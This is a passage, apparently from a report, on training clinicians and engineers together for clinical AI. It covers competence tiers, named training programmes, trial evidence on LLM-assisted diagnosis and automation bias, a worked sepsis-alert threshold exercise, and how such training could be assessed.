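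Hospitals can monitor experienced staff more easily, but not one doctor at a time. By the sample-size formula used earlier for trials, detecting a fall in the adenoma rate from 28% to 22% takes about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so a hospital would have to pool results from a whole department. It should also record workload and the type of patient.

### Objections to shared competence

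**One objection is that a team of specialists may be enough.** In the pneumonia project, a mixed team caught the fault without every member being an expert in both fields. The study of the cost-based software also combined medical and economic expertise. But a team works only if its members know what to ask each other. A clinician has to know that a model is trained to predict a label before she can object to the choice of label, and an engineer has to suspect that an antibiotic order is more than another piece of data before he can ask a clinician about it.

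Clinicians and engineers also tend to misunderstand what the other wants. Hekler and Buettner report that engineers explain a model by showing how it works internally, while clinicians want to know whether its output makes sense for the patient. They add that academic researchers have little incentive to spend time building mixed teams, because a quick paper showing that AI beats doctors attracts more attention. Some shared knowledge makes a team more useful, but the evidence does not show that each member needs to qualify in both professions.

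**Employing a few translators may take less time than training every clinician in depth.** A hospital could employ a few translators, people who know both medicine and AI, to advise everyone else. In a hospital with 1,000 clinicians, a 40-hour course for all of them would take 40,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work. A four-hour course for everyone and three full-time translators would take about 9,100 hours in the first year. The second plan takes less than a quarter as much time, and the translators can keep up with new models.

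This is a strong argument against long courses for everyone, but translators can't replace basic knowledge on the wards. When an alert appears at three in the morning, the doctor on duty has to decide whether to act on it. A hospital with only one translator is also vulnerable if she leaves.

**Curricula are already full.** Each hour spent on AI takes an hour from something else, and the risk of deskilling is a reason not to take it from clinical practice. The objection is weaker if the aim is modest, because medical students already learn about sensitivity, prevalence and how treatment can bias a study, and teachers could use AI examples to explain them. Leddy's *"A new scientific discipline" emerges* quotes an MIT researcher's call for "bilingual" professionals, but the course it describes mainly teaches medical students to read AI research critically, and a computer scientist helps them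 with projects.

**Better tools may reduce the technical skill physicians need.** *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets physicians correct an image classifier without technical training. The classifier may confuse conditions that often appear together on X-rays. The system shows the physician which part of the image influenced the result. She marks the part that should have influenced it, and the classifier retrains on her corrections. Engineers used to translate such feedback into code, which was slow.

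Tools like this reduce the need for physicians to learn programming, but they help less when the label itself is wrong. A physician could correct a thousand images without discovering that the model was predicting cost, or that its diagnosis labels came from billing codes. Shi and colleagues keep an engineer in a supervisory role and regard joint evaluation as essential.

Easy editing also brings risks. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk rose suddenly at about age 86. *Interpretability, Then What?* smooths out the jump so that patients in their early eighties don't miss care they need. Caruana and colleagues had suggested that the jump might be an error, or might be real because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The editing tool can't show which explanation is right.

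A current LLM could probably suggest some of these problems if someone described the data to it accurately, which would help a hospital without a translator. But the person describing the data would have to know which details matter, such as that zero meant "normal" in the heart-rate column.

### How much each group needs

The evidence supports different levels of competence for different jobs:

| Group | Should be able to | Does not need to |
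|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who use AI | State what the tool receives and predicts, recognise its known errors, and decide the case without it | Program, or follow every new model |
| Clinicians who choose or supervise AI | Also question the label, read a validation study and interpret a test on local patients | Build a model alone |
| Engineers who build clinical AI | Trace how each item entered the record and find out what staff will do with the output | Diagnose patients |
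| Translators | Run a local test with specialists' help and explain the results to both professions | Match a specialist in either field |

The case for learning some of the other field is strongest for engineers and for the clinicians who choose or supervise AI. The faults in the cost-based software and the sepsis model arose during development, and a well-informed buyer might have found them before patients depended on the software. Engineers need direct contact with clinical work as well as lectures, because much of what they have to learn, such as why a doctor ordered a test, is not in the data.

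The evidence for teaching AI to clinicians who only use it is weaker. No study described here shows that a general course in AI makes their patients safer. Even with such a course, the doctors who used the cost-based scores could hardly have discovered the bias from their own patients. Brief instruction on each product and regular tests of how well clinicians work without AI are a more defensible use of their time.

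Small hospitals may not be able to employ a translator, but several could share one. Each hospital would still have to test the software on its own patients, because the right threshold for Epic's newer sepsis model differed so much between health systems.

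## Training clinicians and computer scientists together

A hospital that wants translators, or engineers who understand its wards, has to train them or hire university-trained people. Training ranges from a weekend event to a doctorate, and the right choice depends on what the job requires.

### Tiers of expertise

*AI education for clinicians* (Schubert, Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2025) divides medical AI expertise into three tiers. Clinicians with basic skills can use the AI tools at their workplace. Those with proficient skills can also judge whether a tool is useful by reading clinical trials and weighing bias, ethics and cost. Those with expert skills combine clinical expertise with a deep technical understanding of machine learning, so they can work closely with machine learning scientists or develop methods themselves.

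Schubert and colleagues think basic skills would be enough for most clinicians' daily work. They would still prefer every clinician who uses AI to be proficient, because clinicians will largely determine where and how hospitals use it. They want only a select group to become experts, and they don't expect the average clinician to write code. They think clinicians in poorer countries may need more skill on average, because they will often have to adapt models built elsewhere. The preference for universal proficiency is a reasoned opinion that no trial supports.

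In *What do medical students actually need to know about artificial intelligence?*, McCoy, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020) compare AI with magnetic resonance imaging. A physician can order a scan without knowing the physics behind it, but she needs to know when it is appropriate, how to interpret the result and its likely errors, and how to explain it to a patient.

The three tiers cover only clinicians. A matching ladder for engineers could run from observing a clinic to designing a clinical study:

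| Tier | The clinician can | The engineer can | How the engineer could learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Use the tools at her workplace | Say who enters each piece of data, when, and what staff do with the output | Several days on the ward that will use the software, including a night shift |
| Proficient | Judge whether a tool suits her patients | Choose a label with clinicians, and trace an error through a patient's record | Some months attached to a clinical team |
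| Expert | Develop new tools, alone or with scientists | Plan a clinical study with clinicians, including its outcome, comparison group and stopping rule | Supervised work on a real trial, or a doctorate |

A few days on a ward might show an engineer, for example, that nurses enter the 6 a.m. readings at 8 a.m. Even an engineer with the highest level of clinical training still needs a clinician to say which harms matter most.

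### Forms of training

Some courses teach one profession about the other. The University of Toronto, for example, offers interested medical students a two-year certificate in computing. Other courses bring the professions together to work on the same problem, which also gives them practice in disagreeing with each other. The five best-described forms of training differ in how far they do this:

| | Length | Entry | Shared work | Main cost | Output |
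|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datathon | A few days | Clinicians and computer scientists | Mixed teams analyse one set of data | Participants' time | A first analysis |
| AI-READI bootcamp, San Diego | Two weeks, then a mentored year | Any relevant field, with no coding needed | Coding sessions and shared housing | About one teacher for every two trainees | A research project |
| CHIP, Stanford | Two years | An MD or PhD from either side | Research across several departments | Two years of research time, on a federal grant | Research papers |
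| MD/MS in AI, San Antonio | Five years, including medical school | Medical students | Some, in the year at the partner university | An extra year of study | Two degrees |
| Doctorate, UCSF and UC Berkeley | Several years | Nine places for over 280 applicants in 2024 | A year in computer science labs, then work in clinical settings | Several years of full-time study | A PhD from both universities |

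In a datathon, teams of clinicians and computer scientists compete to answer a clinical question using an open database. Datathons are inexpensive and let people find future colleagues, but a few days is too short to learn how staff produced the data. A hospital should investigate the winning model further before considering it for use.

The bootcamp is part of AI-READI, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that is gathering eye images, sensor readings and other data from about 4,000 people with or at risk of type 2 diabetes. Nishihara, Kalaw and colleagues describe the bootcamp's first two years in *Fostering Multidisciplinary Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Education*. Trainees spent about 80 hours on lectures, coding and small-group sessions before starting a year of supervised research. Applicants wrote a 750-word statement and supplied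 one faculty reference. The organisers preferred some university mathematics but did not require it.

The organisers wanted a mixture of disciplines, but the groups contained few engineers. Of the 17 trainees in 2023, 12 came from ophthalmology and one from engineering. One of the seven trainees in 2024 was a computer engineer. Clinicians and biologists could learn to program in these groups, and some of their teachers were computer scientists, but most trainees got little practice working with an engineer at their own level. An organiser who wants a joint course should reserve places for each profession.

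Stanford's Computational Medicine in the Heart: Integrated Training Program (CHIP) is a two-year research programme for people who already have an MD or PhD in medicine, biology, computer science or engineering. Its director, the cardiologist Sanjiv Narayan, wants them to understand enough of each other's field to "talk the same language". The first trainees started in summer 2023 and should have finished in 2025, so someone could now check whether they have published across disciplines, as Narayan expected.

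The San Antonio programme mainly teaches computer science to future doctors. When the programme launched, around 2023, Inside Higher Ed reported that students would spend four years on medicine and one on AI, choosing between computer science, data analytics and autonomous systems. The organisers hoped to have about 15 students within a few years. A student who began medical school at the launch would qualify in about 2028, so it is too early to judge how graduates perform.

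The doctorate in San Francisco and Berkeley covers both fields in the most depth. When the programme's second group arrived in autumn 2024, UCSF said that students rotate through computer science laboratories in their first year and work in clinical or public health settings in their second. The programme had admitted 15 students by then, too few to staff many hospitals, but its graduates could teach others.

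A hospital can also build training into work it has to do anyway. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes six workshops for deciding what a clinical AI system should explain to its users. Students and trainees help set the requirements, which also trains them in AI. If engineers run such workshops before they build a system, when changes are still easy to make, they can learn what clinicians need to check.

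### Evidence that training works

Educators often grade the evidence for a course with the Kirkpatrick model, whose four levels are whether participants liked the course, what they learned, whether they changed how they work, and whether patients' health improved. Studies of AI training seldom go beyond the second level. The same is true of research on AI as a teaching aid. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reviewed 66 randomised trials, and none measured real-life practice or health outcomes.

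*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi's team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), involved 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025. According to LUMS, they all took a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to recognise its mistakes. The researchers then gave a random half of them access to GPT-4o as well as their usual references, and 58 physicians completed the vignettes. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial tested the effect of access to GPT-4o rather than the effect of training.

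Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, against 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time. The preprint concludes that AI education is critical. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians and can't show what the training added.

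A comparison with Goh and colleagues' trial on diagnosis suggests that the training mattered. In Pakistan, physicians using GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher than unaided physicians, which was about 70% of the 39-point advantage GPT-4o had alone. The American physicians, who had no training, gained only 2 of a possible 18 points with GPT-4. However, the Pakistani physicians used a newer model and started from a much lower score. Better software may also help as much as a course, since physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial gained about 10 of a possible 12 points when a structured system showed them the AI's analysis first.

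In 31% of cases, the Pakistani physicians did better than GPT-4o. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and context the model seemed to have missed. They would make good teaching material, because they show when a physician should trust her own judgement. But training doesn't guarantee that she will. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians with the same 20 hours of instruction did worse when some of the AI advice was wrong.

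To test a course, researchers could give every physician the AI and randomly choose who takes the course first. Some of the AI's answers should be wrong, about as often as they are in practice. The trial would show whether trained physicians reject more of the wrong answers and whether they also reject more of the right ones.

Another randomised trial tested whether an LLM can stand in for an engineer. *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) gave 64 junior ophthalmologists two weeks to complete a project on identifying cataracts automatically, with minimal engineering help. Of the 32 who could use ChatGPT-3.5, 28 finished, compared with 8 of the 32 who could not. In the ChatGPT group, 22 finished without any help from engineers, compared with 1 in the other group.

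Two weeks later, 41.2% of the successful ChatGPT users completed a new project without it. That matches 7 of 17 people, so the follow-up seems to have left out some of the 28. ChatGPT therefore helped far more physicians finish a project than learn to do one alone. A current model would probably do even more of the project itself. Finishing a project also doesn't show that the physician chose a sensible label or would notice a fault in the data.

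Studies that compare the same people before and after a course give weaker evidence. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026) tested 326 physicians from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course that Qunaibi prepared and presented. The physicians' average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, but they could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the model may account for most or all of the gain. The researchers considered a control group impractical because the course attracted the participants, but they could have given a control group the same course after the second test.

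*Empowering nursing students during AI era* gives better evidence that students learned something. After ten sessions, the average knowledge score of 1,000 Egyptian nursing students rose from 15.0 to 30.3 out of 32. The study had no control group, but such a large rise is unlikely to come from repeating a questionnaire. The students' acceptance of AI also rose, from 67 to 122 out of 136, but this is harder to count as a success because a nurse who accepts AI more readily may also accept more of its mistakes.

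The weakest studies ask participants to rate themselves. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 students rated their own AI literacy at 3.57 before a course and 4.23 after it. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop for American residents. The share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% (32 of 53) to 79.5% (35 of 44), but the number of confident residents rose by only three. If the residents who skipped the second survey were the less confident ones, their absence could explain most of the apparent improvement.

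The evidence for joint programmes is no stronger. The bootcamp's trainees rated it highly, with perfect averages on three questions in 2024, but only four people answered that year's survey. Nishihara and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, though they plan to. NIH Common Fund's *AI-READI Bootcamp Breaks Down AI Training Silos*, last reviewed in March 2026, calls the bootcamp a promising pilot that needs more research. The published accounts of CHIP, the San Antonio degree and the doctorate describe their aims and students but include no measure of what the students learned.

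### A sepsis alert as an exercise

A mixed team can practise on a decision that neither profession can make well alone. Suppose a hospital is considering a sepsis alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis:

| | Has sepsis | Does not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. That figure alone doesn't settle whether the hospital should use the alert.

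The engineer can judge how far to trust the numbers. With only 50 cases of sepsis, the true sensitivity could be from about 67% to 89%. He checks whether the software used information recorded after a doctor suspected sepsis. He also works out how the software would perform elsewhere in the hospital. On a ward where 10 in 1,000 patients have sepsis, it would raise 8 true alarms and 99 false ones for every 1,000 patients, so only about 7% of alarms would be right.

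The clinician can judge what the alarms would change. She reads the records of the 40 patients with true alarms and finds that staff were already treating 28 of them for sepsis when the alarm came. Only the other 12 alarms would have alerted staff to sepsis they weren't already treating. She also decides how staff should respond. If they give antibiotics after every alarm, 95 patients without sepsis will receive them. If a nurse first examines each patient for ten minutes, 135 alarms will take 22.5 hours, or almost two hours for each of the 12 patients.

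The engineer might then offer to reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold. Suppose sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 98%, so the software gives 30 true alarms and 19 false ones. The clinician looks up the 10 patients whose true alarms have disappeared and finds that 8 were among the 12 whom staff had not yet recognised. This could easily happen, because patients with less obvious signs tend to get lower scores.

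| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 135 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 61% |
| Patients recognised earlier | 12 | 4 |
| Alarms for each patient recognised earlier | 11 | 12 |
| Nursing time | 22.5 hours | 8.2 hours |

The higher threshold doubles the share of alarms that are correct, but it finds only a third as many of the patients whom staff would otherwise have recognised later, and it takes slightly more alarms to find each one. An engineer without the patients' records might choose the higher threshold, while a clinician who saw only the 95 false alarms might reject the software altogether.

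If the hospital can spare the nursing time, the team could reasonably choose the lower threshold and start by running the software silently on a ward where sepsis is common. It would check whether about 12 patients in every 1,000 would be recognised earlier, and whether the nurses' examination identifies most false alarms. It should also warn staff that the software misses 10 of the 50 patients with sepsis, so they need to keep looking for sepsis even when there is no alarm.

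The clinician and the engineer can then swap roles. The clinician recalculates the table for another ward, and the engineer explains what a nurse does after an alarm and why. If either can't, the teacher knows what to cover next.

### Keeping the training current

McCoy and colleagues advised medical schools to teach the lasting ideas about AI rather than technical details. The bootcamp shows that even a technical course can keep its main topics from year to year. Between 2023 and 2024, its teachers added a half-day session on LLMs and started using AI-READI's own eye images, but they still taught regression, clustering, neural networks and the pitfalls of data science. The reading list includes Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the software that predicted spending.

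Schubert and colleagues suggest teaching the basic ideas of AI early in medical school and leaving specific uses until students know enough medicine to judge them. Hospitals can then provide training on their own tools when new staff join and when a tool is added or changed.

Training staff on an updated model can be quick. The 30-minute workshop for residents replaced one journal club, a regular meeting where doctors discuss research papers. When a model changes, an engineer could run the old and new versions on the same past cases, and a clinician could pick ten where the versions disagree. Staff would judge each case before learning the right answer. If the versions rarely disagree, a written notice may be enough.

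Training should also include practice without AI, to guard against deskilling, but learners can still use AI. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first of two experiments, novices who had AI assistance during training were later more accurate both with and without AI. In the second, novices who used AI on earlier cases did better on later cases that they diagnosed without it.

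Novices who used AI during training were more likely to make the same errors as one another than novices who used it only while diagnosing. This matters for hospitals that rely on a second doctor to catch the first one's mistakes, because two doctors who learned from the same AI may overlook the same tumour. In the second experiment, however, using AI on earlier cases reduced the errors that novices shared when they worked alone.

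These experiments involved beginners and a single task, so they don't contradict the Polish study of experienced doctors. The AI also gave a probability of cancer and could highlight relevant features of the scan, which left novices something to work out. He and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which GPT gave students complete solutions to mathematics problems, and the students did worse after losing access. A sensible course would therefore use AI to point out evidence, then have trainees diagnose cases alone and give them feedback.

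Trainees can also learn from an AI's mistakes if an expert discusses them. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* randomly assigned 45 first-year residents in China to three groups that each studied for an hour a day. One group used textbooks and medical websites, and another used only ChatGPT-4o. The third used ChatGPT-4o but replaced one session a week with a meeting where a physician evaluated and corrected its answers. This third group did best. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, and the teacher was a physician rather than a team of clinicians and computer scientists.

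A hospital can apply the same idea to its own errors by holding a monthly meeting. The engineer brings a record of what the software received and produced, and the clinician brings a record of what staff did and what happened to the patient. They work out whether the fault lay in the data, the label, the model or the staff's response. They should also discuss cases in which staff ignored good advice. In the Kenyan trial, there would have been more to discuss about the officers' responses to red alerts than about the alerts themselves.

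### Teachers, credit and pay

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) wants medical schools to design AI courses with students and experts in computer science, ethics, sociology and other fields. The AAMC's *Develop Curricula Through Interdisciplinary Collaboration* also recommends team exercises such as role play and simulated clinics that use AI. This advice is sound, but many schools don't have the teachers it requires.

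At the bootcamp's ratio of one instructor for every two trainees, 80 hours of teaching takes about 40 instructor-hours per trainee if all the instructors attend throughout. A medical school with 150 students per year would need 6,000 instructor-hours for each class, or three to four people working full-time for a year. Medical schools could staff such intensive training only for a few future translators.

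Schools can do more with the few teachers who know both medicine and computer science. The bootcamp's teaching materials are free online. Nishihara and colleagues report that clinicians and engineers teach together at the University of Florida and Carle Illinois College of Medicine, which avoids having to find one person who knows both fields. Schubert and colleagues recommend appointing teachers jointly to a medical school and a computer science department. In 2024, the doctorate at UCSF and Berkeley had five dedicated faculty with appointments at both universities and nearly 70 other affiliated faculty.

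A joint appointment can hurt a teacher's career if each department counts only its own kind of work. Computer science departments tend to reward new methods, and checking an existing alert on one hospital's patients seldom produces any. Before they hire someone, the two departments should agree that local tests and error reviews will count towards promotion. Practising clinicians can earn credit through continuing medical education, the training many doctors must complete to keep their licence or certification. CHoRUS, another NIH-funded project, already runs accredited AI workshops.

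Someone also has to pay for the trainees' time. AI-READI did not fund 11 of the 17 trainees in the bootcamp's first year or 2 of the 7 in the second. Unfunded places favour people whose employer or family can support them. A hospital that sends a physician on a two-week course needs someone else to see her patients. If it expects her to review AI errors every month afterwards, it should schedule time for this, because otherwise she will do the work in the evenings or not at all.

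### Assessing competence

The AAMC recommends testing both knowledge and performance. In a knowledge test, a clinician might calculate how many sepsis alarms will be right. In a performance test, she would work through cases with AI advice while assessors observe how she uses it. *AI Literacy Among Chinese Medical Students*, which relied on students' own ratings, also suggests developing tests based on realistic scenarios.

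A performance test needs separate pass marks for rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything. Ten cases with wrong advice are enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to rank colleagues, because someone who catches 8 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Clinicians should first answer some questions without AI, because a poor result may reflect gaps in their medical knowledge rather than in their understanding of AI. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, only 56% of 148 students knew enough about the medical topic to appraise an LLM's answer. They took the test about eight weeks before their exams, so more might have passed later. Students who lack this knowledge would benefit from more teaching about medicine before more teaching about AI.

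A test for engineers could start with five items from a patient's record. The engineer would explain who entered each item, what a blank means, and whether the item could feed a doctor's suspicions into the model. In a more advanced test, the engineer would plan a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but its output is hidden from the staff treating them. A clinician would then judge whether the ward could carry out the plan.

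Researchers could test joint training by randomly assigning some pairs of clinicians and engineers to train together and others to take separate courses of the same length. Each pair would then examine a model with a hidden fault, such as a label that records spending instead of illness. The share of pairs that found the fault would measure shared competence better than a satisfaction survey, and researchers would not have to wait years for the trainees to graduate.
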